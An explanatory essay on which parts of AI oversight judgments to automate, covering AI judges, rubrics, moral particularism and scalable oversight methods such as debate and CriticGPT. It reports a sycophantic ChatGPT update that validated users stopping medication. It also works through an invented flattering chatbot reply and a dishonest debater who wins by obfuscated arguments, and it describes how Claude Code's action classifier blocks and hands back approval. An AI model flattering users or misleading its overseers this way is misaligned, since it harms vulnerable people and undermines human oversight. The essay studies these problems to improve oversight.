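# Deciding which parts of an oversight judgment to automate and which to leave with humans

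## What is an oversight judgment, and what are its parts?

An oversight judgment is a verdict on whether an AI system's output or action is acceptable. People use these verdicts to train, test, monitor or stop the system. For a long time, people mostly made these judgments by reading what the system had written. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make a large share of them. The practical question is which parts of the work a machine can take over and which should stay with a person.

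Many of the verdicts come during training, when a mistaken one is harmful because the model learns from it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings, so a person doesn't have to look at every answer. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) describes a variant in which a language model supplies the preferences in place of people. Human ratings are rarely the only influence. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, scores responses with several reward signals at once, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weight of those signals shapes the model's behavior, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

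Developers also judge a finished model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 simulated sessions in which one model probed another, while a separate model scored the behaviour on several dozen dimensions. After release, automated checks monitor real use for signs of trouble. If the system is an agent, meaning an AI that acts as well as writes, a person or another system may review each action before it happens. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to approve commands one by one. Since August 2026, a classifier has reviewed them by default on most of its paid plans.

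An AI judge is a language model that receives an AI system's output with instructions on what to look for and returns a score or label, often with a written explanation. It can respond to meaning, whereas older scoring programs counted the words that an output shared with a human reference text. AI judges also have biases. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) lists favouring their own output, sensitivity to the order of the options and a preference for certain styles. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found that AI judges had moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, though their reliability varied a good deal with the task, model and rubric design.

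A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, that a person or an AI judge uses to score an output one criterion at a time. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used a very large one, with 41,180 criteria, to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, all on medical questions. About 70% of the criteria described content an answer should show, and the rest described content it should avoid. A typical answer had twelve criteria, and the AI judge graded each in a separate request.

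### Why anyone would divide the work

AI systems produce too much output for people to read it all. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code and engineers approve it, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites as a sign of how fast the demand for review is growing. In Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, experts read hundreds of the tens of thousands of test transcripts. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) points out that outputs are also getting longer and more complex with each generation of models.

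Reviewers stop paying attention before they finish reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless. But when the company inserted one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a mock environment with nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Even so, their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not fall.

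People are also often less accurate than the machine. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, and Shi and colleagues all found the model more accurate, by roughly 3 to 19 percentage points. The human raters came from an online recruitment site, so these results are weak evidence about specialists.

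All three comparisons needed an answer key, though. A key can exist for whether a sentence is factually accurate, but nobody has one for whether a chatbot should help an adult do something her doctor would advise against. Xu and colleagues similarly write that judgments about whether a model's behaviour fits human intentions need grounding in people, particularly in unfamiliar situations. A single verdict often depends on both kinds of question, which is the main reason to divide it into parts.

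### Seven parts, worked through one case

Decomposition means splitting one judgment into smaller questions that can be answered separately, and recombination means combining the answers into one verdict. An oversight judgment has seven parts: setting the standard, choosing what to look at, gathering evidence, interpreting it, applying each criterion, weighing the results, and making the decision and taking responsibility for it. In practice these parts overlap, and a hurried reviewer may go through all seven in a few seconds.

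In an invented case, a woman tells a chatbot that she has taken an antidepressant for eight months, feels well, and wants to stop this week. The chatbot congratulates her, warns that stopping suddenly can cause dizziness and irritability, and suggests halving the dose for a week first. It adds that plenty of people come off the drug without going back to their doctor, and that she knows her own body best. Was that reply acceptable?

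The judgment depends first on the standard. A psychiatrist might insist that any acceptable reply send the patient to her prescriber before she changes anything. A patients' advocate might answer that an adult is entitled to stop a medicine, and that a chatbot that withholds practical advice makes her more likely to stop abruptly. No program can settle this disagreement. An AI judge could draft a standard, and researchers already have models write medical rubrics. The instructions in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) ask for yes/no criteria that each measure one thing and together capture everything a physician would care about. Specifying a physician is already a choice, since the patient might care about other things. Human values vary between individuals and cultures and change over time, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues stress in *The Cognitive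 Science of AI Alignment*, so whoever adopts a standard is choosing among defensible ones. *The Ineliminable Anchor* adds that even where a machine applies the standard, its authority traces back to people or institutions.

The next part is choosing what to look at, which is easy to overlook because it happens before anyone starts reading. A program can find every conversation in which a drug's name appears near the word "stop", but it will miss a person who writes that she is done with the pills. An AI judge would probably find her. This part also includes deciding how much of the conversation to consider. The grading instructions in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tell an AI judge to score only the chatbot's last reply. Suppose the woman had mentioned, twenty messages earlier, that she had hardly slept for three nights and had never felt so alive. A psychiatrist would worry about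 mania, and a cheerful reply would look much worse. Shi and colleagues had a similar problem in one of their eight datasets, where raters did not see earlier parts of the conversation, which may have affected how often they agreed with the reference answers.

Gathering evidence is easier to automate. A program can look up the drug and confirm that its leaflet warns against stopping suddenly. An AI judge can go further, like the fact-checking model that Jain and colleagues built. That model splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, picks out useful quotations, reasons from them and gives a rating. Neither the program nor the AI judge can recover facts about her situation that the woman never typed. She may be pregnant or short of money, or she may have agreed the plan with her doctor last week. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether the record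 is complete enough to judge.

Simple programs fail at interpretation. A search for the word "doctor" would find it in this reply, even though the sentence containing it steers her away from seeing one. An AI judge should catch that. The remark that she knows her own body best is harder to interpret, because it could be respect for her autonomy or flattery that nudges her towards what she already wanted to do. Two careful readers could disagree about it, and a confident score from an AI judge would not show that either was wrong.

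Once the reading is settled, applying each criterion is comparatively mechanical. The reply meets the criterion of warning about the effects of stopping suddenly. It fails two others, because it doesn't advise her to speak to her prescriber before changing the dose, and it proposes a schedule without knowing which drug she takes and how much. AI judges mostly do this kind of checking, and developers work to keep each check narrow. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* instructs the judge to stick to the one rubric item, "not evaluating in general", and adds that a reply need not contain every example a criterion lists. Such rules settle minor disputes in advance, but they don't help with a criterion such as "supports the person's own choice", which reopens the argument about flattery.

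The next part is weighing. The reply gave a correct warning in a kind tone, but it left out the referral. Someone has to decide whether a missing referral is a modest deduction or makes the reply fail regardless of its strengths. An AI judge can propose a number, and the psychiatrist and the advocate would each propose a different one. Once somebody has fixed the weights, a program can calculate the total. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) uses whole-number weights from −10 to 10. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeats one of its analyses without the criteria about seeking care, removing them from both the points earned and the points available. In the woman's case, that change would remove the most serious complaint against the reply.

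Last, someone decides what to do and takes responsibility for the decision. The developer might leave the model alone, retrain it or hold back a release. A program can enforce a cut-off score, and an AI judge can recommend an action and write out the reasons. Neither can take responsibility if the woman relapses and her family asks why the chatbot responded to her as it did.

A similar case has happened. Users reported in 2025 that ChatGPT had endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. It had reportedly told another person, who had stopped taking their medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, that it was proud of them. That April, OpenAI had released an update that made the model markedly sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and validated their doubts and impulses. The company began withdrawing the update three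 days later.

OpenAI's account shows which parts went wrong. The company already had a standard, because its published description of how its models should behave discouraged sycophancy. The failure began with the choice of what to look at, because no pre-release test tracked sycophancy specifically. The existing tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI had to weigh their concern against those results. It went with the results, which it later called the wrong decision, and it said that interpreting user feedback was its own responsibility. More careful scoring on the existing tests would probably not have helped, because the problems were in the parts of the judgment that come before and after scoring.

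### Three ways to divide the work

The residual human call is the part of a judgment that a person still makes after the rest is automated. What it includes depends on how the designers divide the judgment.

They can divide by case, using a fixed rule to send some outputs to an AI judge and others to a person. This is known as routing. Jain and colleagues routed by confidence, so people rated only the sentences on which the AI judge had low confidence. If the antidepressant conversations were routed this way, a nurse would receive the low-confidence ones and make all seven parts of the judgment on each, or at least those that a written policy had not already settled. She would never see a case that the AI judge got wrong with high confidence, a problem that Shi and colleagues also raise.

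People and AI can divide a judgment by part, so that a person contributes to a case without judging the whole of it. Xu and colleagues had a model break each question into subtasks, answer them and state its confidence in each answer. People supplied answers where that confidence fell below 0.8, and the model then combined the answers into a final response. The parts can also be assigned without using confidence. For example, a clinic could have a program look up the drug, an AI judge score the factual criteria, and a nurse decide for every conversation whether the reply pushed the person towards a choice.

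Or they can divide by time, with people writing the rules beforehand and auditing the results afterwards while a machine handles everything in between. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which the human is "over the loop", setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance rather than approving each decision. Here clinicians would write the rubric in spring and read a sample of verdicts in autumn. A person would read the woman's conversation only if it was in the sample, and by then she would already have decided whether to stop the drug.

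Working systems tend to mix these. In Claude Code, the rules come first, and they include a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. The classifier then reviews actions as they arise. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in one session, approval goes back to the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

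## What makes a part of a judgment fit for a machine?

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before machines could read a conversation. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that contained eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant facts, reasoning inductively from cases to a general conclusion, and exercising judgment. Machines are better at responding quickly and precisely, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.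 A designer who followed the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to the operator.

At least half of the human column of the Fitts list now looks out of date. De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, put the statements to 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents, who on the whole thought that machines had overtaken people at detection, perception and long-term memory. The survey measured only opinion, but de Winter and Dodou had already pointed out that machine learning gives computers a form of inductive reasoning. The 1951 report itself warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and Fitts later called the list trivial and somewhat misleading.

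Judgment is the vaguest item in the human column, and it mostly covers what engineers could not describe. Fitts conceded in 1962 that anyone who understood how a person performs a function could presumably build a machine to perform it, so a failure to build one only shows ignorance of psychology. Critics saw a paradox in this, because it assigns machines every task that someone can describe exactly and leaves people the tasks that nobody can describe. The second half of that rule no longer holds, because language models can do some tasks that nobody can describe. For example, nobody has written down how to tell respect from flattery, yet an AI judge can often give the answer that a careful reader would.

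Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work by stage instead of by ability. Their four stages are information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation, and a designer can automate each to a different extent. In the antidepressant case, a program could find the conversation and look up the drug, an AI judge could work out what the reply encourages, a nurse could decide that it fails, and a program could then flag the model for retraining. The scheme has no stage for setting the standard. An autopilot doesn't need one because everyone on board agrees on the destination, but the psychiatrist and the patients' advocate disagree about what the standard should be.

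Many designers don't use a scheme; they automate what they can and leave the rest to people. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, an article about process plants and flight decks, warned that this leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for doing them. In AI oversight, people might be left with the low-confidence cases, the angry complaints and a button marked "approve", whether or not they are good at those tasks.

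Bainbridge also noticed that designers install a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure that it is deciding well. If human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is unclear whose answer should win when the two disagree. A person can check the details only if the computer works by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even when those are less efficient. An AI judge that writes out its reasons meets this condition only if those reasons are the ones that produced the score.

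### Fuzzy tasks

Whether a person can check the work depends partly on the task. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task crisp if it has clear evaluation criteria, so that people can verify success and experts reliably agree. Proving a theorem is crisp, and so is checking whether the chatbot's reply mentions dizziness. A task is fuzzy if it is hard to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Deciding whether the reply flattered the woman is a fuzzy task.

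A task that is hard to define need not be left to humans. If people judge it well, their verdicts make good training data, and a machine can learn the task without anyone defining it. People are very good at some of these tasks and bad at others. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, though few could say precisely what makes the answer correct. Bowkis and colleagues describe tasks like this as easy to supervise. They include writing, because people recognise good writing reliably enough for a model to learn from their feedback.

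Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise, by which Bowkis and colleagues mean that human judgment about the output is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all share the same bias. Agreement among experts doesn't show that they judge a matter well. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, despite a lack of evidence, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Unlike those physicists, reviewers of AI output often have no way of finding out that they are wrong. OpenAI's user trial before the sycophantic update had good results, which is roughly what one would expect if people are poor judges of whether a chatbot is flattering them.

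Handing such a task to a person is not a safe default, because training a model for human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues describe two options. Developers can train the model on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over, or they can break the hard task into parts that people judge better. Some of those parts will still be fuzzy, and the decomposition helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

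In an essay on automating AI safety research, Carlsmith is similarly more hopeful about work that people can check by experiment or formal proof than about conceptual work, which people check mainly by thinking it over. But both works are about research, where there is usually a fact about whether a result holds. Calling human judgment flawed assumes there is a right answer that people are missing. That assumption is doubtful when nobody has the correct answers to check against, and even when somebody does, the most accurate judge may not be the one who should decide.

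### Accuracy and standing

People can have two kinds of reason for leaving part of a judgment to humans. An accuracy reason is that people judge the matter better than the machine does. A standing reason is that someone is entitled to decide it, or to have a say in it, however well the machine would do. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Boundaries of Automation* that even with a very capable system, people may need to inspect, contest or authorise outcomes for which they are accountable. They object to the common assumption that people stay involved only because current systems fall short. Their example is a physician who relies on an AI system's treatment recommendation but still has to review and authorise it, because the physician remains responsible for the decision.

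Besides accountability, standing can also come from consent and from the right to be heard. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. An employee accused of misconduct should get to respond before the employer decides, even if the evidence is so strong that the response will probably change nothing. Hearing people out often improves the verdict, but their right to a hearing doesn't depend on that.

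The most accurate judge may lack the standing to decide. Suppose the chatbot in the antidepressant case can also act, and it proposes to send the woman's doctor a summary of the conversation. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on whether she would want it. Suppose too that an AI judge predicts such wishes correctly 95 times in 100, and an experienced nurse 80 times. The AI judge still shouldn't settle the matter, because somebody can ask the woman, and a correct prediction that she would agree is not her agreement. Her answer counts even if she regrets it a month later.

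The conflict can also run the other way. A nurse who has known the woman for years might judge the conversation better than any AI, because he knows that she writes this cheerfully only when she is becoming ill. But if the service promised her that no staff would see what she typed, she has a claim against his reading it, even though doing so would improve the verdict.

Standing also depends on which human is in the loop. If a human is needed for accuracy, any competent reader will do, but consent has to come from the woman herself, and accountability has to rest with someone who had the power to decide otherwise. A contractor who clicks through approvals at speed supplies neither. Public acceptance is a separate matter. Bainbridge mentions that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component, but a company could meet that demand with an employee who never changes anything.

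Respecting a person's standing to make a judgment leads to more errors when that person is less accurate than the machine, and those errors sometimes harm other people. If software makes fewer mistakes when checking drug facts, a clinic that has nurses check them by hand for the sake of accountability is accepting extra errors for very little benefit, because a nurse can be accountable for the decision without doing every step that leads to it.

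Fourati and colleagues point out that people sometimes don't know what they want until they have seen some candidates, which is a reason to involve humans that isn't quite about accuracy or standing. A person may start out caring equally about quality and cost, then put more weight on quality after finding that the cost hardly varies. Clinicians who write a rubric are probably in this position. After reading fifty replies without a referral, they may mind its absence far more than they expected. On this view, part of their standard doesn't exist until they have seen the replies, so a machine can't look it up in advance. That is a good reason to involve them early and often, but a weaker reason to trust whatever they settle on, because, as the same paper notes, adding one more option to a set can make a middling one look more attractive.

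### The case against writing moral judgment down

Accuracy might always be a reason to leave parts of a judgment with humans if moral judgment contained something that no machine could capture. A well-known philosophical argument, that nobody can fully write moral judgment down as rules, can seem to show that it does. The argument's premises come from four philosophers, none of whom was writing about AI.

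The first premise is that general words have clear cases and a fringe of unclear ones, and rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts that will turn up. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A motor car is plainly a vehicle, but the rule doesn't settle whether roller skates are. Rubrics have unclear cases too. If the chatbot had told the woman to talk to her pharmacist, two graders might disagree about whether it had met a criterion about consulting her prescriber. By itself this is a modest difficulty, since a committee can rule on whether a pharmacist counts.

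Bernard Williams gave a reason to think that more drafting won't always help. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he discussed concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage, which are "thick" because they both describe and evaluate an act. Someone with no grasp of the evaluation would struggle to say which new acts the word covers. Flattery seems to work like this. A rubric that replaces it with neutral features, such as compliments and agreement, will flag sincere praise and miss the skilled flatterer who disagrees about small things.

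Jonathan Dancy's premise, known as the holism of reasons, is that a feature that makes one act better can make another worse and make no difference to a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, which Dancy wrote, gives the example of breaking the law. Illegality is often a reason not to do something, but it can be a reason to do it, as a protest, when the law interferes with private life. The chatbot's warmth likewise counts in its favour if the woman is frightened, and against it if she has barely slept for three nights and feels wonderful. A rubric that awards three points for warmth in every conversation raises the chatbot's score in the second case, when warmth should lower it.

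McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that however subtle and thoughtful a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong even to the person who wrote it. This can happen without her changing her mind, because no formula could have captured what she originally thought. McDowell expects readers to object that anyone who judges consistently must be following some rule, even an unstated one. He responds with Wittgenstein's example of a man who is supposed to keep adding 2, and who writes the series correctly up to 1,000 but then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The correct numbers fitted the rule but didn't show that it was guiding him. If a hidden formula doesn't explain consistency even in arithmetic, there is less reason to insist that one explains consistent kindness.

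### Does the argument apply to machines?

The argument is a weaker guide to automation than it looks. McDowell thinks any unprejudiced reader should find the central claim plausible, but he claims only that exceptions will occur, not how often. A rubric that goes wrong in one conversation in ten thousand is consistent with that claim and might still do better than a tired nurse.

To count against machines, the argument also requires the premise that a machine can judge only by applying rules somebody has written. That was broadly true of most computers in 1979. Language models learn from examples, which is roughly how Dancy thinks people learn to judge. He compares an experienced moral judge to someone who knows the meaning of "and", a word with many uses and no common core. Language models use "and" correctly without a definition. If moral competence is like that, a machine might acquire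 it, and the argument is a much stronger objection to the rubric than to the model.

Even the rubric avoids some of the damage, because an AI judge interprets a criterion such as "supports the person's own choice" using what it learned in training rather than applying it mechanically. The problems come from what the rubric omits and what its writers fixed beforehand, like the three points for warmth.

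But a model that learns from cases still needs somebody to label the right answer in each one. If psychiatrists label the training conversations, the AI judge will probably learn to fail the antidepressant reply, and if patients' advocates label them, it may learn to pass it. Whoever hires the labellers therefore chooses the standard, and that choice is harder to see than one written in a rubric. The model can also learn the labellers' mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues expect systematic errors from a model whose human supervision was systematically flawed, so a judge of this kind is most trustworthy on the fuzzy tasks that people already do well.

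Wittgenstein's example poses a problem for learned judges too, since any finite set of labelled conversations is compatible with more than one way of going on. Children face the same problem. McDowell's answer, roughly, is that people go on alike because they share interests, reactions and a way of life. Language models have learned from the writing of people who share those things, which probably makes them somewhat more likely to go on as people do. Still, Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make some errors that no person would make, and reviewers may struggle to spot them. A few weeks of agreement with a new colleague justify a good deal of trust in how she will handle a strange case, more than the same record from an AI judge would.

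Defenders of general principles reject an earlier step in the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes one of their replies, which is to write the exception into the principle. If killing an attacker to save one's own life is not wrong, then the correct principle was always that killing is wrong except in self-defence. Rubric writers can do the same by changing "warm tone" to "warm tone, unless the user shows signs of mania". Particularists, who deny that moral judgment depends on principles, doubt that such a list would ever be complete.

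Another reply follows the philosopher W. D. Ross, whose principles identify only what counts for or against an act. A promise, for example, is a reason to do what one promised, but a weightier reason may defeat it. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, explains that such principles can conflict without contradiction because people balance them against each other. This approach looks much like a weighted rubric. It handles conflicts between principles, but the principles don't supply the weights, and it assumes that each feature always counts in the same direction, which Dancy denies.

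Others attack particularism itself. Hooker questions whether the holism of reasons supports particularism, and whether people know what is right in particular cases before they know any general principles. Berker (2007) argues that particularists have no coherent notion of a reason, the idea central to their view, because they hold that nobody can state in finite terms when a feature gives a reason or how the reasons in a case combine.

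Philosophers haven't settled this dispute, but a designer can proceed without an answer. Dancy grants that, on the opposing view, applying principles is far from mechanical, because it takes judgment to see whether a principle applies and what it requires. Both sides therefore expect someone or something to interpret the standard in each case.

Written rules also make a judgment easier to contest. If a developer fails the antidepressant reply under a published criterion about referral, the patients' advocate can argue that the criterion is wrong or that the reply met it. If a judge trained on examples gives the reply a score of four out of ten and no explanation, she has no reasoning to dispute. This can justify keeping the rubric even where the trained judge would be slightly more accurate.

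## How do scalable oversight methods divide the work between people and AI?

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people supervise AI work that is too large or difficult to check unaided. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the shared idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. The methods differ in who splits the problem, who answers the smaller questions, who combines the answers, and what is left for humans to judge.

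### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification in 2018. As AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described it on the podcast AXRP (2021), developers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then takes a larger task, such as choosing a destination for a trip, splits it up, gives the pieces to the model and combines the answers. Developers train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together, and the person uses the second model to do an even larger task. After enough rounds, a single model should be able to do what would otherwise take a huge tree of assistants.

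In each round, the person splits the task and recombines the answers, while models answer the small questions. The finished model does all three, so the person's only remaining input is the example they set during training. OpenAI's account of the method, quoted in the course notes *AGISF Week 4*, assumes that someone who can't judge a whole task can still identify clear smaller components of a given piece. The first experiments didn't test this assumption on people. They used five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, for which the researchers already knew how to combine the small steps. Models trained this way did about as well as models trained directly on the right answers.

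Recursive reward modelling, also from 2018, applies the same idea to evaluation. People train models on smaller tasks whose results would help them evaluate a larger one, then use that help to rate the larger output. A reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the process can repeat at the next level. People decide what help they need, models supply it, and people use it to give the overall rating, which can depend on material they have no time to check.

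In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a version of both methods on whole novels, using OpenAI's GPT-3. A fixed program, rather than a person or a model, cut each book into an average of about 200 sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised batches of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. It learned from example summaries that people wrote and from their choices between pairs of model summaries.

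The labellers judged each summary only against the text that the model had been given. At the upper levels, that text was a set of summaries, so a labeller could approve a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to consult the book, but their models could process too little text at once. Judging by section also saved time, because reading and summarising a whole book took a person over 13 hours, more than fifty times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

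To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the model's were much worse on average. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, as one would expect if errors accumulate. If each of 200 sections independently had a 1% chance of a serious error, about 13% of books would have none.

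Some of the failures came from splitting the book into sections. In one section of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only that section and reported a marriage proposal. Summaries could also lose a resentment that builds through small details, because each detail was too minor to include in a chapter summary. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but even a better reader given only that section would lack the context needed to tell that he was asking for a dance.

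### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who decides which gave the most true, useful information. In the recursive form of debate, one system defends a claim by splitting it into smaller claims, and the other picks the one it thinks is false. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to check.

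The antidepressant case could produce a debate like this, in which the defender argues that the chatbot's reply was acceptable:

- The reply was acceptable.
  - Its warning about stopping suddenly was accurate.
  - Its suggested schedule was safe for her.
    - Halving the dose for a week is safe with her drug.
    - The chatbot knew which drug she was taking.
      - She named the drug in her fourth message.
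  - It left her free to consult her doctor.

The challenger attacks the claim about the schedule, then the claim that the chatbot knew which drug the woman was taking. The defender points to the fourth message, which mentions sertraline. The challenger responds that the woman was talking about her sister's prescription. A nurse reads that one message and agrees with the challenger. If both sides accepted at the start that every supporting claim must be true, the chatbot's reply fails, and the nurse doesn't have to read the rest of the conversation.

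The AI systems split the judgment into smaller questions and answered most of them, and a rule agreed in advance combined the answers. The only step left to a human was to read one message, though people had to accept beforehand that those three claims were what made a reply acceptable. Debate can also locate a disagreement without making it easier to settle. If the challenger had attacked the claim about the doctor instead, the nurse would probably still have had to decide whether the remark that the woman knows her own body best was respect or flattery.

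In principle, the judge needs to read very little of a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the number of bits a judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the computation in dispute. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, 23 bits of the debate are enough.

Debate has had mixed results in experiments with real judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve. The starting figure was below chance partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief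 about the topic. The debates corrected some of those beliefs, but final accuracy was still not far above chance. When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can win by supporting a false conclusion with a many-step argument whose flaw nobody can find. The honest debater may know that one of the steps is wrong without being able to say which. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated arguments problem after running practice debates between people.

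For example, a debate could be about whether the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, is itself prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can only guess which. After several rounds of guessing, the debate will almost certainly have reached a small range with no factor in it. The judge correctly finds no factor there and so declares the dishonest debater the winner.

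Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded with a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits the claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, predicts whether it is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. The prover is rewarded when the estimator's next set of probabilities conflicts with the previous set in the predicted direction. In the final round, a person's answer replaces the next set of probabilities.

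If one of the ten ranges contains a factor and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of being empty and still maintain that the number isn't prime. Whichever range the prover picks will probably be empty, so the estimator will be off by only ten percentage points, and the prover no longer gains much by arguing dishonestly.

The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. An honest prover must be able to answer every smaller claim that might come up, and the person's answer in the final round must be right. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If a true argument isn't stable, the honest prover may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol then errs towards rejecting arguments, and a dishonest prover gains nothing from instability.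 The guarantee holds only on average over many questions. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a simpler protocol with a guarantee for each individual question. In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose the defender says that two-thirds of the papers do, when in fact there is no majority. Then the defender must have falsely listed at least a sixth of all the papers as support, which is at least a quarter of the list. A challenger who picks a listed paper at random has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie, and ten independent picks would catch one about 94% of the time. If the defender instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one false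 listing could change the result, and the challenger might have to check all 50. The protocol lets the challenger object that such an argument is too sensitive, and the defender then loses. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if all it gets from people is their answers.

Stability is a reasonable requirement for a literature review, but many oversight verdicts aren't stable, because a single claim can overturn them. A reply about antidepressants can be dangerous if the user has mentioned three sleepless nights, however many other claims count in its favour. If a verdict requires a hundred claims all to be true and one is false, checking one claim at random finds the false one only 1% of the time. An honest defender could therefore lose with an argument of this form.

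### AI critics

An AI critic reads an answer and points out errors in it, and a person decides whether the criticism is right and how much it matters. This doesn't require splitting the task into a tree, but the critic in effect chooses what the person looks at. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe CriticGPT, a critic they built at OpenAI. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug, which gave them an answer key. They then trained the critic on the programmers' ratings of its criticisms.

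CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors who spent around fifty minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone. They often deleted a comment but less often added one of their own. They were mostly checking the problems CriticGPT had found, which doesn't help much with problems it misses.

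McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The critic was clearly finding real flaws, though some reviewers may have agreed with it because it sounded convincing. The code samples were also short, while bugs in large programs can be spread over many files.

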